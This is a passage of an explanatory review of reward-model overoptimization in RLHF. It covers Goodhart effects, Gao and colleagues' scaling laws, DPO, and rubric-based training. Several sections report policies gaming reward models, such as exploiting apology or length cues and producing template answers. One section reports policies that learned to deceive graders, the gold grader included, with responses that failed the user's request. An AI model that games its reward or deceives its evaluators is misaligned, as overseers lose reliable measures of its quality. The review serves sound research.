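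Revel and colleagues then used a regression to estimate each feature's *feature imprint*, the number of reward points associated with it when the other labelled features were equal. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF therefore made the scores depend more on harmlessness, as intended, and less on eloquence, which was not an intended target. This is strong evidence against the idea that reward models learn only surface cues, although the regression can't rule out that harmless responses share some feature that nobody labelled.

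Revel and colleagues use *alignment resistance* for the share of pairs that a reward model ranks against the human label. This share fell from 43% before training on HH-RLHF to 26% afterwards. The remaining errors included 18% of all pairs that the model had also ranked wrong before training, and 8% that it had previously ranked correctly. Training corrected a different 26% of all pairs. So this reward model was far from memorizing all of its training data.

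Some of those errors may be errors in the labels. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. Where it favored one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as the label did, but on only 34% of the pairs that both ranked the opposite way. The reward models may have extended the intended concept correctly despite careless labels, or GPT-4 Turbo, though trained separately, may share their mistaken preferences.

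A test of tone suggests that at least some of the errors are real. The team had another language model change the tone but not the meaning of 1% of the pairs, and the later model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, and no other feature the team checked had a statistically significant effect.

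### A reward for apologizing

A cue can do much more damage when a policy trains on the reward model's scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this, and its training collapsed. The paper gives no figures, so this example doesn't show how common such failures are.

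They also don't show where the cue came from, but safety comparisons are one possible source. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, for surface features that predict the label. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted it with 100% precision. A reward model trained on similar comparisons could lower its loss by rewarding the apology itself, and it would then get a perfect score on a benchmark with the same pattern.

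Apologies had the opposite effect in PRISM. When a preferred response opened with something like an apology, Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models gave it a lower probability of being preferred on held-out pairs. PRISM's users mostly wanted answers, and responses there that open with an apology often fail to give one. Two reward models can therefore score the same words in opposite ways, depending on what accompanied those words in training.

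### Retraining on the errors

If reward models extend the wrong cues, training them on counterexamples should help. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used an automatic method to find responses that a reward model scored wrongly, then retrained it on the original data plus corrected pairs, which made the training set about 10% larger. They tested the retrained models on four changes that should not affect which response is better: padding, capital letters, repeated phrases and misspellings. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals, though they did slightly worse with capital letters.

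Retraining reduced accuracy only slightly. On 512 unaltered test pairs from each dataset, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF (three pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails (nine pairs). Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the retrained models are robust in general. Their method finds errors but doesn't explain them, and no search through possible texts can find them all.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs scored by one reward model to identify six cues that a policy might exploit, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning against such cues improved three reward models on two bias tests and largely preserved their general accuracy.

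### The wrong concept, or no concept

A network can learn "longer is better" as a concept and extend it far beyond its training data. In the toy case, such a network overrates the 600-word answer because it extends a wrong rule. If a network had learned no concept, its scores for long answers would depend on accidents of training and might be high for one 600-word answer and low for the next. Local fit, as defined earlier, covers both kinds of network, since neither can be expected to be right outside the training data. But they call for different remedies, and several findings help to tell them apart.

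Errors from a wrong concept should be consistent. If a person prefers a one-word answer, separately trained models that rely on length will all favor the longer one, and the average *p* will be well below 0.5. Models with no concept would err in both directions, so their average would usually be closer to 0.5. In PRISM, the pairs with the lowest average *p* when held out, but a high average after training, typically had very short preferred responses. A rule would also produce the nearly linear effect of length.

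Consistency also matters for ensembles, because disagreement between networks can reveal that they lack a concept but not that they all share a wrong one. The five toy networks from the earlier example all overrated the padded answer, so it won even after a penalty for their disagreement. If instead five networks with no concept scored it at 7, 5, 1, 0 and −3, the average would be 2 and the standard deviation 3.6. The same penalty would then lower its score to −1.6, and the 300-word answer would win with 3. Eisenstein and colleagues found both problems in real reward models, which often disagreed about the best response but all favored lists.

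A wrong concept should also be easier to repair, because many errors have one cause. Pathmanathan and Huang's retraining fits this, since a modest number of corrections helped with several kinds of altered text. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) changed fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons and reduced its sensitivity to several kinds of spurious cue without lowering its benchmark results. Such a small change should not have helped with so many errors if they were unrelated.

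However, a reward model's apparent rule about length may be part of a broader rule about seeming helpful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work reporting that responses exploiting a preference for length and responses exploiting a preference for flattery produce nearly the same internal states in a reward model, and that a detector trained on one kind also detects the other. If so, a developer who corrects only for length would leave the rest of the rule in place.

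Some failures do look as if the reward model is applying no concept at all. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports meaningless text that outscored good answers. The text's score fluctuated as it grew longer, then suddenly jumped. On held-out pairs of ordinary text, the annotated features left about half the variance unexplained in PRISM and more in Community. Some of that variance will be noise or the effect of features that nobody annotated, but some may be accidents of training.

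The evidence that reward models learn wrong concepts is strongest on readable text with an unusual amount of some familiar feature, such as length. Reward models can evidently extend a property well beyond particular examples, but in these cases they learned the wrong property. Comparisons that include enough short good answers and long bad ones could correct this. Until then, a wrong concept may be more dangerous in training than an erratic score, because a score that rises with length rewards the policy for every additional sentence, while an erratic score gives it no steady direction to follow.

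## What happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model?

A test set contains whatever responses its makers collected, whereas best-of-*n* with 60,000 samples keeps only the response that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning can make such responses common, but the training data contain very few of them. If a reward model learned from 90,000 pairs of the starting policy's own responses, only about three of those 180,000 responses would rank in the top 1 in 60,000 for their prompts. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about the responses that heavy optimization selects.

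Optimization also tends to select overrated responses, because when two responses are equally good, it favors the one the reward model overrates. A reward model that had extended the right concept would still pass the test of optimization, because its highest-scoring responses would also be the best ones.

### Replacing people with a larger reward model

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2022, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, so the training data for the proxy reward models contained no noise.

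The starting policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers. The team optimized it against each proxy with best-of-*n* and, separately, with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and used the standard deviation of gold scores as the unit.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of samples grew:

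| Samples | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as the sample grows, because adding candidates can't lower the best score. The gold score fluctuates on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls.

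### Two laws for the gold score

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score *R*:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. The team found the formulas by trying candidates on their data, not by deriving them from a theory.

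For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain is 1.25. The gain returns to zero at *d* = 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples. Doubling β makes a large difference:

| Samples | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold gain, β = 0.2 | Gold gain, β = 0.4 |
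|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With the larger β, the gold score peaks at only 12 samples, and by 1,400 the whole gain has gone.

Later work helps to explain the first term. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that if the true quality of responses is normally distributed, a policy at a KL divergence of *K* from the starting policy can improve on it by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. For best-of-1,000, this limit is 3.4 standard deviations. A perfect judge would come close to it, because the best of 1,000 normal draws is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average.

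Optimizing against an imperfect proxy achieves only part of that gain. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) prove in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* that under very gentle optimization the gain, in standard deviations, is approximately √2·ρ·*d*, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true quality. If α in the best-of-*n* law means roughly the same thing, α = 1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The correlation is measured on ordinary responses, which a proxy can score well even if it only fits locally. The β term describes what happens as the policy moves away from those responses, so it is more direct evidence of whether the proxy has extended the concept.

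Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-*n* law using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The gold scores followed the formula. The proxy's own scores looked almost linear in *d*, but a straight line predicted them poorly at high KL.

The reinforcement learning law falls more gradually after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score would peak at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8 and return to zero at 148 nats. The two methods have different coefficients in practice, so this example shows only the shape of the curve. The formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near that point. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first but reached a higher gold peak.

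### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and the decrease was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a given size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size. Larger reward models therefore helped mostly because their scores stayed more reliable under further optimization.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the later fall, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, training four times on the same comparisons gave 0.684, and training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies generally improved faster above the 2,000-comparison threshold, but they did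 not need many fewer comparisons to reach it. Gao and colleagues note that this last result conflicts with some of their unpublished findings. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the peak gain kept rising with more data, but at a slowing rate.

Policy size had little effect on how soon or how much the policy exploited the proxy's errors. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may break down for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

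The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, but it raised the proxy score. It made training settle at a lower KL divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also found that a penalty didn't prevent the gold score from falling. They trained policies against language models that graded each response from 0 to 9 without reasoning in writing first. Larger graders, up to 14 billion parameters, generally delayed the fall and gave a higher peak gold score, but every policy trained against them ended with a high proxy score and a poor gold score.

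### Optimization without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which takes the formula for the best penalized policy and solves it for the reward. That policy multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(*r*/β), where β is now the penalty coefficient, so the reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to starting probability, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy to minimize that loss, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

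During this training, the policy writes no responses for a reward model to score, so it can't search for overrated ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. Instead of a gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare each summary with one from the dataset.

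With a weak penalty, most policies did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, while the 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape of their best-of-*n* law, fitted about equally well. The results support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula describes it.

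Rafailov and colleagues explain how a policy can go wrong without searching. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives them equal probability. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of A and B, so it is lowest when the two are equal. A policy that gives A and B 45% each and C 10% has the same loss as one that gives A and B 5% each and C 90%. Disconnected comparisons also leave relative scores undetermined in an ordinary reward model, but here the gap directly affects what the policy writes. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data.

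Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the implicit reward they could predict from length alone, using new summaries that the policies wrote for held-out prompts. Length explained more of the reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more for policies that a strong penalty had kept close to the starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies had a smaller β, since a reward that depends mostly on length will be wrong wherever longer summaries stop being better. But correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline in win rate, so length can't be the only cause.

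Accuracy on preference pairs predicted these outcomes poorly. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation, among policies of the same size, between the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs and the quality of the policy's summaries. Gao and colleagues had suspected that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, but their evidence for this was weak.

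### Written criteria instead of a learned score

Many developers now use *rubrics*, lists of written criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. This method doesn't fit a score to preference pairs, so its failures can't be due to the Bradley-Terry loss or to gaps in the comparisons.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning on medical and scientific questions. During training, GPT-4o-mini checked the answers against the rubric criteria. Every 20 steps, the team tested the policy on a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers. Claude, which cost 20 times as much, supplied the gold score.

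On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with criteria written by physicians, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score rose to a peak of 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly templates, with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit.

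Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed difference in strictness between the two graders can't explain this, because it would shift the gold curve without bending it. They acknowledge that the gold grader's errors might change as the policy changes.

To address this, Yang and colleagues randomly leave out some of the criteria at each training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. Suppose one answer beats the others only because it opens with a tidy summary, which satisfies the criterion "well organized". If they drop half the criteria, that advantage disappears on about half the steps. An answer that is better on ten criteria will usually keep its lead. On average, dropping criteria only shrinks the advantages, so any benefit must come from making the reward for a single trick less reliable. They present this as their motivation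 and don't claim to have proven the mechanism.

The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, in percent, after training with all the criteria or with about 30% or 50% of them dropped.

| Policy size | Medical, none | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
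| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria helped by up to 7 points on science and 3 on medicine. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and it hardly changed the peaks. The 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak with all the criteria, 18.0 with 30% of them dropped and 16.4 with 50% dropped.

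The medical gains may be noise, since almost every figure comes from a single training run. The team trained twice with half the criteria dropped independently in only one case, the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine. The late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, and the second is no better than training with all the criteria. The gains on science are larger and less likely to be noise.

Dropping similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick, scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria independently. The 2.8-point gain comes from the same 4-billion-parameter medical model and is measured against the weaker of the two runs that dropped criteria independently. Neither run that dropped similar criteria together scored higher than the stronger of those two.

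### When the gold score is wrong too

A gold reward model is itself a neural network trained on limited data, so its scores on heavily optimized responses are also extrapolations. Gao and colleagues' experiment therefore shows how well small networks extend the judgements of a larger one, which may differ from how well they extend a human concept. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the pothole 0.55 and the correct answer, a sponge, only 0.48.

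Researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But a larger network of the same family may share the smaller one's mistakes, and any error they share goes unnoticed. Gao and colleagues built their proxies and gold model on GPT-3, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to people. Their setup also leaves out cases where human labels don't match what people want, for instance because a response only looks right.

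Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how badly a gold score can mislead. Their gold grader was gpt-oss-120b, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a grade. The team taught some of the smaller graders to imitate this reasoning, then trained policies against them. The gold score kept rising, apparently without overoptimization. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the graders, including the gold one, with responses that failed to do what the user asked. One such policy, built on the small Llama-3.1-8B, also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence that people would be satisfied, although a falling one is good evidence that something has gone wrong.

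The result can also depend on the criteria given to the gold judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on medical rubrics with a strong grader, then had three leading language models compare its answers with those of the starting policy. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they were not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less often correct. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Yang and colleagues' gold score also comes from rubrics, so it may understate how much their policies got worse.

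Synthetic labels can also be too clean. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback with language models, showed no overoptimization in best-of-*n* when its labels contained no random errors, and results kept improving with more samples. Results declined when the developers flipped 25% of the labels, the lowest rate they tried that caused a decline. Gao and colleagues saw a decline without noise, so noise isn't necessary for overoptimization, but an experiment with clean labels may miss a decline that human labels would cause.

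Direct evidence from people is scarcer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a human evaluation of a policy at two points in ordinary PPO training. The policy had improved by step 79 but was much worse by step 158, although the proxy score had kept rising. This shows that human judgements can follow the same rise and fall, though two checkpoints can't establish the shape of the curve.

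Choi and colleagues tested the start of the curve more precisely, using existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They gave high-scoring items more weight instead of training a policy, and predicted the gain with a formula of the same form as the best-of-*n* law. For summaries, at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, the average gain in human rating was 0.215 points, and the prediction was off by an average of 0.017. With only the formula's first term, the average error was 0.031. Best-of-2 already has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, so these results cover only the beginning of the rise, far from the peak at 6.25 nats in the worked example.

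## Why does true quality fall while the score keeps rising?

A gold score that rises and then falls doesn't prove that a reward model only fits its training data locally, though that is probably the explanation in some cases. A reward model can produce the same curve on responses similar to its training data, and the most local learner imaginable doesn't produce it at all.

### Noise slows the gain but can't reverse it

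Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with a proxy score of *s*, the average gold reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\, s.$$

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the slope is 0.8, so responses that score 3 have an average gold reward of 2.4, and the other 0.6 is noise. Best-of-1,000 with a perfect judge would give an average gold reward of 3.2. With this proxy, the selected responses have an average score of 3.6 and an average gold reward of 2.9. If the noise has a variance of 4, the slope is only 0.2 and the average gold reward falls to 1.4, but it still grows with every extra sample.

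This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues point out that if this effect were the only problem, the gold score would never fall as the proxy score rose. Their gold scores did fall, so something else must have caused the drop.

Some shortcuts behave much like noise, in that selecting for them raises the score faster than the quality without necessarily lowering the quality. Length is one example if informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but length itself does nothing for quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic process revised a model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. After one revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, the pass rate for the model's explanations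 rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision with which the model identified defects did not change.

Independent noise has another limit, whatever its distribution. For any given amount of noise, a better response gets a higher score, so a method that favors high scores must favor better responses on average, if only slightly. Best-of-*n* might gain almost nothing from a very noisy proxy, but its average gold reward can't end up below the starting policy's. A gold score that falls below its starting level is therefore evidence that the errors depend on the responses. (In reinforcement learning the evidence is weaker, since training can also damage a policy in ways unrelated to the reward.)

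### Rare but enormous errors

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that starting policy.

A policy can raise its average score by making a few vastly overrated responses slightly less rare. Suppose the chance that a response scores above *t* is 1/*t*³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 points to the average score, with a KL divergence from the original policy of 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in a million adds the same 1.5 points, with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. If the tail were exponential,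 with a chance of *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, raising the chances to the same levels would add about one point and require about one nat at either threshold.

Such a policy writes almost the same responses as the starting policy, so its true quality is almost the same, and a KL penalty does not discourage it. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selection. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to where it started. With this kind of error, the gold score can therefore rise and then lose its gains. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, they prove that quality keeps rising without limit.

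They then checked whether two open reward models have heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and its reward would rise by only about 0.02 points.

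That makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for most overoptimization. Normalization also caps many reward models' scores, which is further evidence against heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might find heavier tails, or that the OpenAI reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment might have differed from the open ones. Their preferred explanation is that error and quality aren't independent.

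### Errors that depend on the response

The obvious form of dependence is a feature that tracks quality within the range of the training data but not outside it. This is called *extremal Goodhart*. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, much as in the toy case, and expect this kind of failure to be the main cause of the β term that bends their curves down. They did not test this, but they note that other models trained in the same setting wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

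If they are right, new comparisons of the policy's current outputs should help by bringing those outputs within the range of the reward model's training data. Assuming that α and β stay the same each time, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a distance *d* into *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score. With the earlier illustrative values for reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4 and a KL divergence of 20 nats), four stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. The part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise would remain.

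Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested the explanation more directly by penalizing unusual responses. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal state on typical responses to grade-school math questions. A large prediction error probably means the response is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the reward. With the plain reward model, best-of-*n* accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

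This result supports extremal Goodhart less strongly than it appears to, because selecting the most typical response and ignoring the reward worked nearly as well, with a peak accuracy of 81.3% and a final accuracy of 80.3%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, selecting by typicality alone ended at 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for the reward model alone. Typical answers are evidently more likely to be correct, so a penalty on unusual ones would help even if the reward model's errors were spread evenly. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the small network had to predict the features of a random network instead, which made the method work much less well. Accuracy at 512 samples then reached 74.9% at best, compared with 81.0% in the matching test with the reward model's own features. So the penalty works better when it targets responses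 that are unusual in the reward model's own features, as one would expect if the reward model's errors cluster among those responses.

Distance from the starting policy isn't necessary for a fall, however. Wahi notes that a proxy can already be badly wrong close to the starting policy, and a small change can then concentrate probability on the error. An example from Kwa and colleagues goes further. True quality is normal with a variance of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one point from the average, but for the mediocre ones in between it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. This noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. The results are still bad:

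| Proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.29 |

A response that scores 4 is nearly always a mediocre one with a lucky score, because excellent responses are much rarer. About one response in 55 scores 4 or more, so best-of-*n* soon reaches that score as *n* grows. (The paper says that average quality tends to zero as the score rises further. It actually rises slowly back toward 1, but only at scores that few responses would ever reach.) Nothing in this example lies outside any training range, so quality can fall just because the reward model scores ordinary responses erratically.

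### Which mistakes do the most damage?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a formula for the damage. Rank all the starting policy's responses to a prompt from 0 to 1 by proxy reward, and again by gold reward. Let *g*(*u*) be the gold rank of the response at proxy rank *u*. If the proxy reward is the proxy rank itself, the best penalized policy beats the starting policy with probability

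$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du},$$

where β is the penalty coefficient. The KL divergence depends only on β, so two proxies with different errors can be compared at the same KL divergence. The win rate is a weighted average of gold ranks, and the weights grow exponentially with the proxy rank. At β = 0.1, or 1.3 nats, the top tenth of the proxy ranking has 63% of the weight and the bottom half has less than 1%. Misranking bad responses among themselves therefore costs almost nothing.

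Zhang and colleagues look at proxies that rank most responses correctly but reverse the order of the best ones. The formula gives these win rates:

| KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Top 10% reversed | Top 50% reversed | Top 80% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 66% | 66% | 60% | 47% |
| 0.65 | 81% | 80% | 63% | 38% |
| 1.3 | 90% | 89% | 60% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 92% | 55% | 25% |
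| 3.6 | 99% | 91% | 51% | 21% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 50% | 20% |

If the proxy reverses the ranking of the top fraction *c* of responses, the policy ends up choosing the response whose true quantile is 1 − *c*. With the top 10% reversed, the win rate peaks at a little under 93% and then falls only to 90%. It falls below 50% only if the reversal covers more than half of all responses.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy among high-quality responses is what matters. I would put it slightly differently. The weights follow the proxy ranking, so what matters is how good the highest-scoring responses actually are. Confusing excellent responses with very good ones is much less harmful than ranking a few terrible ones at the top. Suppose a proxy ranks everything correctly except the worst 0.1% of responses, which it puts first. At a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, equal to that of best-of-1,000,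 those responses have 63% of the weight, and with further optimization the win rate goes to zero.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy is a function of the gold reward alone, so equally good responses must get equal scores. This rules out shortcuts such as "longer is better", which in the toy case scores answers of 100 and 500 words 1 and 5, although both have a quality of 1. The formula still holds without this assumption if *g*(*u*) is the *average* gold rank of the responses at proxy rank *u*.

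### Sharpening the top of the scale

Zhang and colleagues tested their conclusion with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, then revised the list to distinguish between two responses. The pairs came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or a varied group of 16 leading models. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. They also checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences, counting ties as errors. All figures are percentages.

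| Pairs used to revise the rubrics | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Agreement on stronger responses | Agreement on weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great, varied pairs | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

The second and third rows fit the theory. Compared with a good pair, a great pair improved agreement more on the stronger responses and less on the weaker ones, and it led to a better policy. The last two rows fit less well, because varied pairs gave higher win rates despite slightly lower agreement on the stronger responses. Four rounds of revision also produce a more detailed rubric, which should leave fewer ties whatever the quality of the pairs.

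Since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, some of the gain could reflect its particular biases. But scores also rose on two benchmarks with expert-written criteria, from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance. In longer training runs, the policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse. The best rubrics delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

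A side experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears more directly on extension. They trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on pairs of health answers, written either by the policy's own starting model or by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on Gemini's better answers produced the worse policy, with a win rate of 22.4% compared with 26.8%. Using both kinds of answer raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not change the health benchmark score, which suggests that the extra data taught the reward model what a judge prefers but little about medicine. With about 5,000 pairs of each kind, what the reward model learned from one model's excellent answers did not carry over well to another model's answers, though Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have succeeded with far larger datasets.

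### A learner that doesn't extend at all

A theoretical model by Aouad and colleagues in effect provides a good test of the link between falling curves and local fitting, because it gives the curve for a learner that is as local as possible. In the model, every response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A comparison therefore gives information only about the two responses in it, and the learner has to treat every response it hasn't seen compared as average.

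With *M* comparisons, it knows about at most 2*M* responses. Only a fraction *p* of them will be suitable answers to a new prompt. The best policy picks the most promising of these, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws limits how good it can be. Combined with the limit from the KL divergence *K*, this gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

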